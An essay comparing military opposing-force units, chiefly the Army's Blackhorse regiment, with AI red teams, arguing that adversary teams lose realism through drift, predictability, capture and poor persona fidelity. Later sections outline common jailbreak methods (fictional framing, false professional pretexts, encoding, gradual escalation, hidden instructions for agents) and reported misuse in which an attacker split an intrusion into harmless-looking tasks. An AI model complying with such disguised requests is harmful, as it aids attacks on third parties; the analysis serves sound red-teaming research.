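# Keeping Dedicated AI Adversary Teams Realistic

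## Standing adversary teams and what makes them realistic

A standing adversary team is a group whose permanent job is to play the enemy against its own organisation's units, plans or products, so that the organisation finds its weak points before a real enemy does. Armies have kept such teams for decades, and AI laboratories now use them to find out how people can misuse their systems, manipulate them or make them fail. The value of the work depends on its realism, which tends to fade over time and means different things for different jobs.

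The US Army's National Training Center, in California's Mojave Desert, has had a resident unit playing the enemy for most of its history. Since 1994 that unit has been the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, nicknamed Blackhorse. Visiting brigades fight it in what NGAUS, the National Guard's association, describes as nearly two weeks of unscripted mock battles across 1,000 square miles, using lasers instead of live ammunition. Blackhorse's soldiers know the ground far better than the visiting brigades do.

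In May 2025 the visiting unit was the 2nd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Armored Division, a formation built around tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. Two of its staff officers later discussed the experience on *Thinking Inside the Box* (2025), a podcast from the Operations Group, National Training Center. Pavlakis and Towles (2025) give a more detailed account from the opposing side in *Winning the Tactical Reconnaissance-Strike Fight*, written for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They describe leading an infantry platoon on loan to Blackhorse.

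Their platoon and its neighbours climbed the ridges above the main east-west routes, where they could see up to fifteen kilometres. Trucks armed with antitank missiles drove through the passes below and hit the visiting brigade while it was still spreading out. The brigade never seriously tried to take the ridges. It had one success, when its drones found the infantry company's supply trucks and command post and its artillery destroyed both, but it didn't follow up with an attack. Next the brigade tried to break through Blackhorse's main defensive line and capture a town called Razish. Observers in the hills passed targets to the guns, and when the surviving vehicles came within two kilometres, the infantry opened fire with missiles and the breach stalled. The third phase went much the same way.

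This is one account, by two soldiers on the winning side who want the Army to build a new kind of company, but it still shows what the arrangement is for. Both sides were free to choose how to fight as the brigade tried to take the hills from Blackhorse, and those choices decided the result. Blackhorse won despite being the weaker force. Its commander and four fellow officers, writing for the Modern War Institute in August 2025, put its strength at 40 per cent of an armoured brigade's combat power.

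### Who plays whom

Blackhorse is an opposing force (OPFOR), a military unit that plays the enemy in training exercises, often as its permanent job. In 2018 the U.S. Army listed three other professional OPFOR units, in Louisiana, in Germany and at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas. NATO adopted the idea later than the U.S. Army. Its Joint Warfare Centre first tried an OPFOR in 2012 with a handful of borrowed officers and made it a permanent branch in April 2017, according to Colonel Peter Teeuw, a former head of the branch.

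The unit, team or organisation under test is the blue side. Exercise control, also called the white cell, is the group of referees who set the rules, judge the results and can overrule either side. An exercise is free play when the referees let both sides choose their own actions and either side can win. The Marine Corps Gazette's *Opposition Force 2025* (2019) quotes the Corps' doctrine manual *Warfighting*: "only in opposed, free-play exercises can we practice the art of war." But a writer in Small Wars Journal complains that in most training the OPFOR is a role player, often with a script, who is there to let the visiting unit meet a training objective.

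That complaint points to a tension in the job itself. The *TTC Student Handbook* (2020) summarises US Army rules as calling for an enemy that thinks freely and does not cooperate. Teeuw reproduces NATO's working definition, which requires a realistic and challenging force that enables the commander to meet "the agreed training objectives". An OPFOR therefore has to serve those objectives while fighting as a realistic enemy, and the objectives can interfere with how it fights.

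A red team is any group that an organisation sets up to attack or challenge its own systems, plans or assumptions. A red cell is a small red team, usually in the military or the intelligence services, that attacks sites or argues from the adversary's point of view. Usage varies, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) treats the two as distinct, though often confused. In its usage, a red team challenges the organisation's own thinking, while a red cell adopts the viewpoint or persona of an adversary.

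The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, divides red teams into three types. A surrogate adversary plays the enemy or competitor, as Blackhorse does, or as hackers do when they break into their employer's network. A devil's advocate attacks the organisation's reasoning. The board's example is a 1998 committee under Donald Rumsfeld, which had the same data on ballistic missiles as the intelligence agencies but reached different conclusions about the threat. An independent judge acts as a sounding board for whoever appointed it and often consists of people who have held senior posts elsewhere.

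A surrogate adversary, which plays the enemy, cannot replace a devil's advocate, which questions the plan's own assumptions. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, points out that a plan can do well in a wargame and still rest on a false assumption about supplies or allies, because the game tests the plan only against enemy moves. She served on US Central Command's red team, which in 2013 questioned the assumptions that Afghan forces would hold off the Taliban and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. She reports that many commands have since closed the standing red teams that questioned their own reasoning but kept their red cells, which play the enemy.

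### What AI red teams do

An AI red team looks for ways an AI system can go wrong under attack. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the basic form, in which testers learn what a model must not do and then try one approach after another until the model does it. By late 2026 the target is often an agent, a model that reads files and web pages, runs software and works on a task for hours. Testers can also check whether hostile text in a document diverts the agent from its task, or whether the agent oversteps its permissions even when there is no attacker.

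The large laboratories run their own red teams. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test the strongest models, sometimes before release, and so do outside evaluators, whose agreements with the laboratories set how much access they get. All of these teams divide the work between people and automated attackers. People tend to supply new ideas, specialist knowledge of fields such as biology or fraud, and judgement on whether a doubtful answer counts as a failure. Automated attackers, usually language models instructed to play an attacker, produce variations on an idea, try thousands of them and do a first round of scoring. This division is changing because better models can also do more of the inventing.

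Most of these teams fit only loosely into the Defense Science Board's category of surrogate adversaries. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that the field had no best practices, and some practitioners argue that red teaming need not involve emulating an adversary at all. The disagreement is partly about words, and partly arises because "playing the adversary" can mean two different jobs.

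### Imitating an enemy, or finding anything an enemy could do

The first job of an adversary team is to imitate a known adversary, for example by fighting as a particular army would or attacking a model as a particular kind of fraudster would. The second is to find anything that any adversary could do, including things no adversary has thought of yet.

The US Navy's programme on the security of its ballistic missile submarines did the second job. It began in the early 1970s to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit. Its analysts judged threats by physical principles, technical feasibility and what was practical at sea, without considering culture or geopolitics, so they didn't have to imitate anyone. For instance, whether a distant sensor can detect a trace of a submerged submarine depends on the water and the sensor, not on how Soviet admirals behave. The programme lasted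 for decades, helped by steady funding and access to a senior official outside submarine management, and the Defense Science Board cited it as a success.

Even that programme relied on judgements about the adversary, because physics could settle whether an attack would work but not which attacks mattered. During the Cold War, the programme assessed whether the submarines could survive for hours, which was enough to deter a nuclear exchange. Afterwards the standard became days or months.

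A missile defence programme from the 1990s sits between the two jobs. A task force worried that officials were neglecting crude ways of defeating the defences, so the missile defence organisation gathered groups of about half a dozen young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees. It gave them no classified information about the system and asked them to design countermeasures, often to build them too, with commercial software, ordinary machine tools and shop-bought electronics. Several of the devices went on to real flight tests. The engineers were not pretending to come from any country. Their realism lay in what they lacked, and they were convincing on that point because they really did lack it. (The board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had taken much notice.)

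To imitate an adversary realistically, the team has to get right what the adversary wants, which moves it would make first, when it would give up, and what it could not do. For discovery, it is enough that somebody with the assumed access, money, skill and time could carry out the attack. Both jobs need a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and can do, and what they would attack. The threat model for discovery can be little more than a list of the attacker's resources, but imitation also requires a description of the attacker's aims and behaviour.

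The difference matters most when interpreting results. If a tester with only an ordinary customer's access gets a model to give seriously dangerous help, the vulnerability is real no matter whom the tester was imitating. But suppose a laboratory reports an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal under a stated scoring rule, of 2 per cent. That figure describes the laboratory's own attempts, and it is a useful estimate of how often criminals will succeed only if those attempts resembled what criminals would try, in similar proportions. A tester who can inspect the model's internals may also find failures that no customer could reach. Those failures are useful to know about if a thief might steal the model, but counting them would overstate the risk of ordinary misuse.

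CSET describes much AI red teaming as discovery. It notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, so failing to find one is little evidence that the system has none. It is a mistake to read such work as a forecast.

Blackhorse is closer to imitation, but it imitates a composite enemy. The Army builds its OPFOR from the current and expected capabilities of several possible enemies, and over the years the regiment has fought as the fictional Krasnovians, as the militia of a fictional Bilasuvar Liberation Front and now as the fictional Donovians. The Army assumes that a brigade able to cope with this mixture can cope with whichever real enemy it ends up fighting.

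### Four ways the realism goes

Long service can damage an adversary team in four ways.

- Doctrinal drift is a growing gap between how the adversary team fights and how the real adversary fights.
- Predictability sets in when the blue side has met the same team so often that it prepares for the team's habits instead of the enemy's.
- Capture is the loss of the team's independence to the side it is supposed to test.
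- Poor persona fidelity means that someone playing a persona, the particular attacker they have been told to play, does things that attacker would not or could not do.

The Defense Science Board had already listed capture among the typical causes of red team failure. For surrogate adversaries, it added mirror-imaging, which a glossary from the University at Albany (2019) describes as the biased assumption that an adversary shares one's own worldview, values and way of deciding. Mirror-imaging is the most common cause of a poor persona. If uncorrected, any of the four can leave the organisation facing a stylized attacker, a simplified figure based more on the team's habits or the test's convenience than on evidence about real attackers.

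Drift and poor persona fidelity are mainly problems for imitation, because a team that isn't imitating anyone doesn't need to resemble them. Predictability and capture harm discovery just as much as imitation. A team that always searches in the same places, or has learned which findings its hosts would rather not hear, will miss holes even if its physics is sound.

### Where the military comparison is weak

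An army exercise mainly trains people, while an AI red team mostly tests a product. Engineers can copy that product, reset it and attack it thousands of times, which no one can do with a brigade.

Armies also test equipment in these exercises, so the contrast is only partial. *Black Jack Soldiers, Operational Evaluation Command drive Learning at Speed* (Yano, 2026) describes a later rotation at the National Training Center in which a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division used 39 new or modernised systems while Army evaluators sent daily reports to its leaders. But the same rotation shows how little one run can establish. At one point high winds grounded the brigade's drones and its losses rose, but nobody could replay the day in still air to check whether the missing drones were the whole reason. *Black Jack brigade drives Transforming in Contact at NTC rotation 26-02* (Williams, 2025) nevertheless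 quotes the brigade's commander as saying that "this rotation proved we now own the solution". With an AI model, a tester can easily restore the starting conditions, change one thing and run the attack again a thousand times, which makes it possible to measure a success rate.

The two sides also learn differently. In the desert, both adapt during the fight. *The Dead Zone and the Empty Battlefield* (Black, Fulcher and Ratta, 2026), written by Blackhorse officers, describes how the regiment spread its units out to protect them from two brigades' drones, and how the drones found them anyway. A model under test typically starts each attempt with no memory of the last. The blue side learns later, when developers retrain the model or add a filter. Failure also has few consequences for the AI tester. Blackhorse's officers say they must avoid losses before the main battle, and a real criminal risks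 a closed account or an arrest, but an automated attacker can fail 900 times and keep trying. Unless the test penalises failure, it favours persistence that many real attackers could not sustain.

The comparison is stronger where people are part of the defence. If the exercise includes the staff who watch for misuse, decide whether an alarm is genuine and shut off accounts, the defenders can tire, learn and misjudge as soldiers in a brigade do. CSET found that most AI red teaming covers a single model in isolation, so exercises that include these staff are the exception.

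The four failures, however, don't depend on what is under attack, because they arise in the attacking team and in its dealings with the blue side. AI red teams also have employers, habits and a picture of the enemy that goes out of date. Automation may make these failures worse. A laboratory can copy its attacker as easily as its model, and in a table of results, ten thousand attempts by one stylized attacker look much like ten thousand attempts by many different real attackers.

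## How the model of the enemy goes out of date

An OPFOR can only be as accurate as the description of the enemy it works from. In the US Army, that description takes shape in four stages. Intelligence analysts study foreign armies, doctrine writers turn the findings into manuals, each training centre draws up a plan from the manuals, and soldiers act out the plan in the field. Each stage adds errors that are hard to correct in later stages.

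### From the analysts to the desert

For decades the analysts belonged to the intelligence staff of the Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), which the Army merged into a new Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) in 2025. They never have a complete picture. FM 100-61, a U.S. Army manual from the late 1990s, warned trainers who wanted to copy a particular country that some facts would be secret and others might be unavailable at any level of classification. It suggested filling the gaps with matching parts of the Army's generic enemy. That is a sensible workaround, but the soldiers who train against the result can't tell which parts came from evidence.

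Newer models are more detailed, but not necessarily based on better evidence. T2COM's *How China Fights Against a U.S. Army Brigade Combat Team* (2026), written partly for OPFOR teams, describes how a Chinese heavy brigade would attack an American one. A week of reconnaissance and jamming is followed by six phases over about 24 hours. The brigade uses 6 to 12 mobile electronic warfare systems at the start and a main assault group of 30 to 50 armoured vehicles. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so this timetable must be based on doctrine, exercises and equipment rather than on observing a modern Chinese brigade in combat.

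Manuals are slow to change. Dunn (2020), a branch chief on TRADOC's intelligence staff, noted that many of the Army's main OPFOR manuals were nearly ten years old. Their writers also choose which tactics to include. Dunn describes the generic enemy as a collection of the best tactical practices of armies and armed groups around the world, combined to form the most dangerous opponent a brigade could meet. Such an enemy may be harder to beat than any real army and may combine strengths that no real army could afford or organise together.

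The training centres then adjust the enemy to suit the lesson. *Opposing Forces (OPFOR)*, a 1993 Army newsletter article by Lovering, Capllonch and Connelly, explains how the National Training Center did this with its Soviet-style regiment. In the centre's scenarios, the regiment supported a division that was only supporting a larger army, so it had low priority for artillery and aircraft. The planners did this deliberately because they wanted tanks and missiles to decide the battle, which was what visiting units had come to practise. The regiment therefore had Soviet organisation and tactics, but without much of the massed artillery that was central to the Soviet attack as the Army taught it.

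Limits on money and equipment cause further errors in the field. Mario Hoffmann, who directed the Army's OPFOR programme, said in the U.S. Army's *Jungle and arctic training highlighted at AUSA Global Force Symposium* (2024), "We cannot build everything." An undated briefing by the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, apparently from about 2000, lists some of the compromises. The laser equipment that simulated one antitank missile reached two kilometres, half the missile's range, and the regiment's jammers did not work against radios that hop between frequencies. More recently, the regiment has disguised American Stryker vehicles as BTR-87s, a Russian type that few forces use, according to The War Zone's *Army Has Newly Modified Vehicles For Impersonating Russian And French Types*.

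Even the training terrain can be unrealistic. *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), an Army intelligence assessment, compares Razish, the mock town in the Mojave, with a Chinese urban training area at Sanjie. Razish covers 0.5 square kilometres, and many of its buildings are shipping containers. Sanjie covers 0.8 square kilometres and has several buildings of more than six storeys. Each extra storey gives defenders more places to shoot from, so a brigade that has fought only through Razish has had an easier time than it would in a real city.

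### From the Soviet regiment to China's army

The Army set up its OPFOR programme in the 1970s and declassified a large amount of material on the Soviet and North Korean armies for trainers to use. Red Thrust, a detachment at Fort Hood in Texas, taught American units to fight like Soviet ones. When the National Training Center opened in 1981, its resident enemy was a Soviet-style motorised rifle regiment.

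The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but the training centre in California kept its Soviet-style regiment. Lovering and his colleagues explained in 1993 that the future threat was uncertain, and that until it became clearer the centre would keep an enemy that could put pressure on every part of a visiting unit. In Louisiana, the Army had instead blended selected capabilities from 16 Third World armies into one fictional force. The OPFOR in Germany was still Soviet, but its divisional structure was different from California's and, judging by the labels, newer ("Division 89" rather than "Division 80 Modified").

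In 1994, TRADOC announced a general replacement in its draft *Light Opposing Force (OPFOR) Operational Art Handbook*. A "capabilities-based" model, which defined the enemy by what it could do instead of by its nationality, would become the basis for the OPFOR at all the training centres. FM 100-61 describes the result as a sparring partner "representative, but not predictive, of actual threats". Trainers could assemble it from modules, with a tank-heavy force for a rich opponent and an infantry force for a poor one. The regiment in the Mojave announced in its briefing that "The Krasnovian Army Has Changed!" It had given up set Soviet patterns and added guerrillas, and it claimed to be harder to predict. TRADOC checked twice a year that the regiment was following the new doctrine.

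The composite then became more irregular. *Changing the Training Paradigm*, an undated set of Army slides, describes a shift from a "monolithic" threat to a "capabilities-based" one and finally to an "asymmetric" one, which would attack alliances, computer networks and public opinion as well as troops. In 2010 the Army finished TC 7-100, the manual that introduced the hybrid threat. *Red Diamond* (2010), a newsletter from the Army's threat analysts, defines this as a mixture of regular forces, irregular forces and criminals working together for mutual benefit.

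The latest change is a return to copying specific armies. By 2020 TRADOC was preparing separate manuals on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian tactics. At the Army's OPFOR conference in early 2024, according to the U.S. Army, TRADOC's Ian Sullivan recalled briefing General James McConville, then chief of staff, on moving from a capabilities-focused OPFOR to one based on real threats. McConville told him the Army had to know China's forces "like we knew the Soviets". Several training centres, including the one in the Mojave, have since adopted Indo-Pacific scenarios in which the enemy is Olvana, a fictional country with the Chinese army's weapons and tactics.

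### A composite enemy or a named one

Dunn supports the composite because a brigade has to master a long list of tasks, and historically no single foreign army has had the equipment, organisation and tactics to test all of them. The composite also reduces the risk of preparing for the wrong war, since a brigade trained against one country's habits might have to fight a different country.

The argument for a specific enemy is that a composite hides the differences between real ones. Lieutenant General Milford Beagle, who then commanded the Army's Combined Arms Center, told the 2024 conference that soldiers should not be surprised the first time they meet a Chinese brigade. Dunn accepts this for units with a likely opponent, and recommends the country manuals for rehearsals and for exercises tied to a region. She does not mention that people can find errors in a named enemy by comparing it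 with the real army, while a composite can go out of date without anyone being able to point to the error.

How much this matters depends on what soldiers learn from a good OPFOR, which the Army studied before the National Training Center opened. *Battlefield Realism* (Warnick and Smith, 1981) examined whether facing a well-trained Soviet-style force changed what American soldiers had to do. If so, the Army would need to write new training objectives; otherwise, the soldiers mainly needed to get better at their existing jobs.

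The researchers first questioned tank and infantry soldiers from the 194th Armor Brigade, whose platoons had defended against a simulated Soviet attack in 1978 amid smoke, tear gas, explosions and jammed radios. Only 13 participants were thought to still be with the brigade. The researchers used their answers to help write a questionnaire for a much larger group, the participants in a Marine Corps test of a light antitank vehicle at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. That test repeated three missions many times, and lasers and a computer scored the hits. The researchers surveyed and interviewed 124 people there, 77 from the American side and 47 from the OPFOR.

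Of the 77 people on the American side, 46 said that no part of their job had needed changing and 24 said that some part had. In interviews, most of the changes people described turned out to be the same work done faster and with fewer mistakes. Crews did make a few real adjustments. They shortened their fire commands, opened fire at longer range and learned to pull back before the enemy came within about 1,500 metres. Seventy of the 77 thought regular exercises against an OPFOR would improve their skills.

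These are soldiers' opinions of their own performance, and the study had no comparison group that faced a poor OPFOR. Crews probably learned a good deal from the laser scoring alone, since those who thought they were well hidden found out at once that they weren't. They also fought over the same ground repeatedly and could learn which landmarks were in range. Still, the result favours the composite for basic training, because the OPFOR's speed and numbers forced the Marines to improve, and a fictional army can have both.

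The study provides much less evidence about the skills for which a specific enemy should matter most. The Marine test left out smoke, jamming and artillery, and each mission started just before first contact and stopped soon after. Everything approaching was hostile, so nobody had to identify whose vehicles they saw. A brigade that must find a Chinese headquarters or see through a Chinese deception needs knowledge that these exercises did not test.

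Warnick and Smith also found that players on both sides doubted that Soviet troops would really charge across open ground under fire, or keep following a dead leader's last order after it had stopped making sense. The researchers defended the tactics with articles about the German army's experience of fighting the Soviets in the Second World War. The tactics may well have been authentic, but the reassurance offered in 1981 rested heavily on German officers' memories of the 1940s.

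### When the enemy changes and the manual doesn't

Doctrinal drift happens in two ways, which need different remedies. The real enemy may change while the manual stays the same, or the team may depart from its manual because something else works better in the exercises.

The Soviet-style regiment of 1993 had clearly outlasted the forces it was modelled on, but the Army knew this and kept the regiment for its training value. The gaps listed at the 2024 conference are closer to ordinary ageing. Two years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the participants concluded that the Army's OPFOR units still needed better drones and electronic warfare equipment to reflect Russian practice, and more antitank missiles for their infantry. One TRADOC analyst pointed to cheap racing drones that fly at more than 80 miles an hour. The analysts plainly knew what was happening in Ukraine, but turning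 that knowledge into equipment at the training centres was slow.

The US Air Force's aggressor squadrons, whose pilots play enemy fighters, have had the same trouble with aircraft. The first squadron formed in 1972 with T-38 trainers and later flew the F-5, a small fighter similar to the Soviet MiG-21 in size and performance. Its pilots visited other units to teach them to fight an aircraft unlike their own, and the squadrons later became the regular enemy in the large Red Flag exercises. The Air Force disbanded them around 1990. It brought two back in the 2000s at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, with F-16s and F-15s, and added units that imitated enemy air defences, satellite jamming and hacking.

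In 2014 the U.S. Air Force closed its F-15 aggressor squadron, which played the enemy in training, to save money. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017. The Air Force reopened the squadron in 2022 with F-35s because an older fighter cannot imitate a stealth aircraft on radar. The J-20's existence was well known during those five years, so better intelligence would not have fixed the problem.

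China's army also changes partly in response to the American one. It runs its own OPFOR units, and the one at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia is structured like a US combined arms brigade. China began issuing new training standards in 2018, and American analysts now call its army a "learning adversary". A US Army manual on how it fights will therefore start to go out of date before it is published.

### When the team leaves the manual behind

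It is hard to find clear public examples of an OPFOR abandoning its manual because something else wins, though some cases come close. An OPFOR has little reason to record that it has stopped imitating anyone, and when the manual already calls for a flexible, thinking enemy, it is difficult to define what counts as departing from it.

In a 1979 test of aircraft attacking tanks, an American battalion played the Soviets. Red Thrust, which had helped train this OPFOR, reported so many problems with its performance that Warnick and Smith decided not to rely on the test's data. They later wrote that it had been very difficult to keep the unit's tactics Soviet. They linked this to the disbelief they had met among the Marines, since soldiers told to use tactics they consider foolish tend to slip back into their own. They expected the National Training Center to have the same problem unless it kept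 teaching its OPFOR, especially the officers, about the Soviet system.

Blackhorse's recent reorganisation is harder to judge. Its officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, say that the regiment's leaders spent six months in 2024 and 2025 debating whether they could still give visiting brigades a tough enough fight. They responded by creating Centaur Squadron, which uses scouts, antitank vehicles, drones and jammers to watch and attack a brigade up to about fifteen kilometres out. The officers cite the war in Ukraine as a model for this layout, so the change may have made the regiment more realistic. But the debate began because the regiment was struggling to do its job against larger units, and the same change suited both the Mojave and Ukraine. A harder test would be a change that real armies have made but that would cause Blackhorse to lose more often.

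Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* described the results in February 2026. The regiment jams visiting units with equipment ranging from backpack sets to copies of high-powered Russian systems. It intercepts video from visitors' drones, and when an operator leaves coordinates on the screen, it directs a simulated strike at that location. It also uses generative AI to produce false orders and to imitate visiting commanders' voices, training it on recordings of their speeches and ceremonies.

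These weaknesses are real, and a visiting brigade is better off learning about them in California. But a foreign brigade might not exploit them as well or as often as the regiment does. Captain Jake Thomas, who runs the regiment's information warfare section, has been there for seven years and fights eight to ten battles a year against visiting brigades. That is roughly sixty battles, more practice against American brigades than any foreign officer can have had. The regiment also has more jammers and drones than a typical brigade.

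Its style of command may be even less foreign. Colonel Kevin Black, the regiment's commander, credits its success under jamming to junior leaders who act without waiting for approval. American officers call this mission command and teach it as their own doctrine. It is very unlike the rigid enemy of 1981, and Black explains it as a lesson for the rest of the US Army, not as a copy of Russian or Chinese practice. TRADOC knows about the general danger. A leaflet by its intelligence staff, TRADOC G-2 (2021), advertises a course that teaches OPFOR planners to follow doctrine while "minimizing bias and tactical mirroring".

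### What AI red teams practise and what criminals do

AI red teams have no equivalent of TRADOC. Instead of an OPFOR manual, they usually have a library of known attacks and a list of things the model must not do. In a typical attack, the tester puts a forbidden request inside a story, gives it a false professional purpose, disguises it in code or another language, or works up to it over a long conversation. Testers also hide instructions in documents and web pages when the target is an agent.

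The laboratories' reports on misuse show a partly different picture. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and North Korean operatives who had used its models to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that the malicious users it had found were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster.

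The Chinese group told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, a standard false pretext that would be familiar to any red team. But the group also split the intrusion into small jobs that looked harmless separately, and a test that scores one answer at a time could pass every one of them. The fake employees' requests were even less like the usual test. They needed help with job applications, interviews and everyday programming. The test would not have counted any of these requests as attacks, so the attack success rate would be zero even if the model had helped with all of them.

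However, red teams shouldn't just copy the threat reports. A laboratory can only report the misuse it catches, and it chooses which cases to publish. Careful attackers, and those who run open-weight models on their own computers, will mostly be missing. A red team that trained only on these cases would learn last year's methods from the least careful attackers. An elaborate attack that no criminal has yet tried is also worth finding when the goal is discovery.

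An AI tool may also be only a small part of a longer operation. Suppose thieves spend months studying a company, lure its staff into sham job interviews and use what they learn to hijack an AI tool the company runs. A red team that tested only the tool might find a way to hijack it, but would learn nothing about the interviews or how the steps fitted together.

### The charge that AI red teaming has narrowed

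*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that this narrowness departs from red teaming's original purpose. By its account, red teaming began as a critical thinking exercise in which a group challenged the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. The paper argues that AI companies have reduced this to looking for flaws in a finished model, so they miss failures that arise when the model interacts with users, other software and the organisation around it. It recommends that a red team ask which of the organisation's own actions and omissions could make the system fail in actual use.

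One proposal is for red teams to work at two levels. They would keep testing the model, but they would also review the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the start, for example, they would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Later they would examine the data, the suppliers, the monitoring and the people who respond to incidents. Findings from each level would guide the other. If the red team found a weakness in the model, it could review the system again, and it could use what it learned about how people use the system to choose which attacks to try on the model.

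Their history doesn't quite support the charge that AI companies have corrupted the original form of red teaming. It starts with the Prussian army's war games in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and continues with Cold War simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union. By their own account, the US military built its formal training in challenging assumptions much later, after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq. AI companies have taken up one old form of red teaming and largely neglected another.

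The description of current practice is better supported. CSET found that most AI red teaming covers a single model in isolation, and such testing would miss cases like the fake employees. But Majumdar and colleagues offer no measurements of their own, and they don't compare broad and narrow red teams to see which finds more of the failures that later occur. They also acknowledge that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to probabilistic systems, and that their proposal would require organisational changes and tools that don't yet exist.

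A red team's scope can also be too broad. A team responsible for data protection, suppliers, incident response and the decision to build the product would be doing much of the company's risk management, and could easily have less time to think like an attacker. This broader review is closer to the work of the Defense Science Board's devil's advocate, and a separate group could do it.

The narrowing also looks like the second way that military teams drift, which is to keep doing what works in their own exercises. Attacks on a single model are easy to run and score. A team whose managers count the flaws it finds has good reason to keep running these attacks, and developers who train an automated attacker on the score reward it for nothing else. Majumdar and colleagues point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. If so, a team could get steadily better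 at breaking models while its picture of the people who misuse them becomes less accurate.

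## How repeated contests make attackers predictable

An adversary team that repeatedly attacks under the same conditions gets better at the moves that win under those conditions and has less and less reason to try others, while the defenders learn what to expect and train for it. After some years, both sides can be very good at a contest that no real enemy would fight in quite the same way, even though both have acted sensibly.

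### Why Blackhorse nearly always won

In the late 1990s Blackhorse fought with technology from the 1960s and 1970s, the oldest equipment in the active Army, and still beat almost every brigade that came to the Mojave. Its commander at the time, Colonel John Rosenberger, tried to explain why in a 1999 essay, which the Center for International Maritime Security later republished in three parts. *Insights from the National Training Center’s Opposing Force, Pt. 1* starts with organisation. The regiment's tanks, infantry, engineers and other arms lived, trained and fought together all year. A visiting brigade was usually a temporary collection of units from different divisions or bases, and many of its officers didn't know one another.

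The regiment also deliberately kept its training narrow. It used only three manuals, and its companies practised a handful of battle drills over and over. New soldiers had to pass tests before they could fight. They first learned to use the ground, largely on terrain walks, which Rosenberger considered the cheapest and most influential training the regiment had.

Before each battle the staff worked through three or four possible plans, playing out the visiting brigade's likely moves against each. Seven or eight hours after the commander issued his orders, the leaders met at a large model of the ground and spent about two hours rehearsing at least two of the plans. Reconnaissance teams walked their routes across the model and named the posts they would watch from. Each company then held its own rehearsal with every vehicle commander present, so that a corporal could take over if the officers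 were lost. As a result, according to Rosenberger, very few battles differed much from the regiment's plans.

He thought extra practice and familiar terrain alone did not explain the record. He believed the regiment had realised the full potential of its people and equipment, and that other brigades could do the same if the Army organised them permanently and let them train as often.

Much of his evidence fits the simpler explanation equally well. A terrain walk in the Mojave, for example, teaches soldiers about that particular terrain. He says that a new regimental commander could give his staff detailed planning guidance within minutes after a couple of months in the job, which is easier to believe if the battles resembled one another. He also says that the regiment's commanders could almost read their opponents' minds, but those opponents were American officers using the same doctrine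 the commanders had learned. Foreign officers would have neither advantage.

The Army has been more willing to credit practice. The U.S. Army's *30 years of training excellence* reports that the OPFOR trains in the field more than 200 days a year and calls the result a "home field" advantage. Breaking Defense called constant practice the biggest secret of the regiment's success, and one the Army could not afford to copy in every brigade.

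The Army later reorganised its brigades as permanent combined-arms teams, much as Rosenberger had wanted, but a reader commenting on the republished essay pointed out that Blackhorse still regularly beat them. So organisation can't have been the whole explanation, although nobody can say how much the change helped without win rates from before and after it. Another reader proposed a better experiment, sending Blackhorse to the Army's training centre in Louisiana, where it should still work well as a team but couldn't use its knowledge of the Mojave's passes.

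Knowing the ground does not win battles without skill. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American cavalry troop ran into an Iraqi brigade on a former Iraqi training ground. The Strategy Bridge's *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting* recounts that the defenders knew the area and the Americans lacked proper maps, yet the Americans won easily. Blackhorse's record most likely reflects excellent drills and teamwork that constant practice in one place made more effective there than they would have been elsewhere.

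### A harder enemy can still be the wrong one

A long run of victories shows that an opponent is hard to beat, but it is very weak evidence that the opponent is realistic. Some trainers think difficulty is what matters. In *Peace Time*, a short opinion piece, Colonel Pipiyeh (2002) argues that soldiers should train against someone smarter, tougher and better equipped than any plausible enemy. He credits the 1991 victory over Iraq to years of preparing for a much stronger enemy.

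This works when the harder opponent demands more of a skill that soldiers will need anyway, such as shooting quickly and accurately, but not when it punishes something that would be sensible elsewhere. Army Times' *Army training sites don't simulate future battlefields* reports an example from Major Robert Rose of the Modern War Institute. Units in the open desert learn to move their command posts often, because a stationary post will soon be found and attacked. In Ukraine there are more trees to hide under and Russian drones are everywhere, so units prefer to keep their command posts under cover. Moving makes the posts easier to see and disrupts the commander's control of the battle. A better OPFOR could make this problem worse, because the more reliably it destroys stationary command posts, the more firmly visiting brigades will learn to keep moving, which could get them killed in a forest.

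The record also does not show how much the visiting brigades learned. GAO's *Military Readiness*, a 1999 report by Congress's auditors, found that the training centres had collected large amounts of data but had never standardised it, so the Army did not know how much the exercises were improving its units. GAO also urged the centres to add more of what soldiers were likely to meet in future wars, including cities, terrorists and civilians. Victories over brigades in open desert could not have revealed those gaps.

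Rosenberger's claim that battles nearly always followed the regiment's plan seems at odds with ordinary military experience. The Marine Corps Association's *Current Training and Maneuver Warfare* quotes Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's view that battles rarely go to plan, and that when they do, the winner was usually far superior or the loser utterly incompetent. Rosenberger might answer that his regiment was far superior in teamwork, but another possible reason is that it had fought much the same battle in much the same place many times before.

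### When defenders train for the team

Visiting brigades have strong reasons to prepare for this particular opponent. Colonel Mike True writes in the Army War College's War Room that each active unit goes to a training centre every two or three years, at a cost of up to $30 million. Commanders believe their reputations depend on the result, so they spend heavily on preparing to beat the OPFOR. Much of the skill disappears afterwards as people move on, and as many as half of a unit's leaders may change in a single summer.

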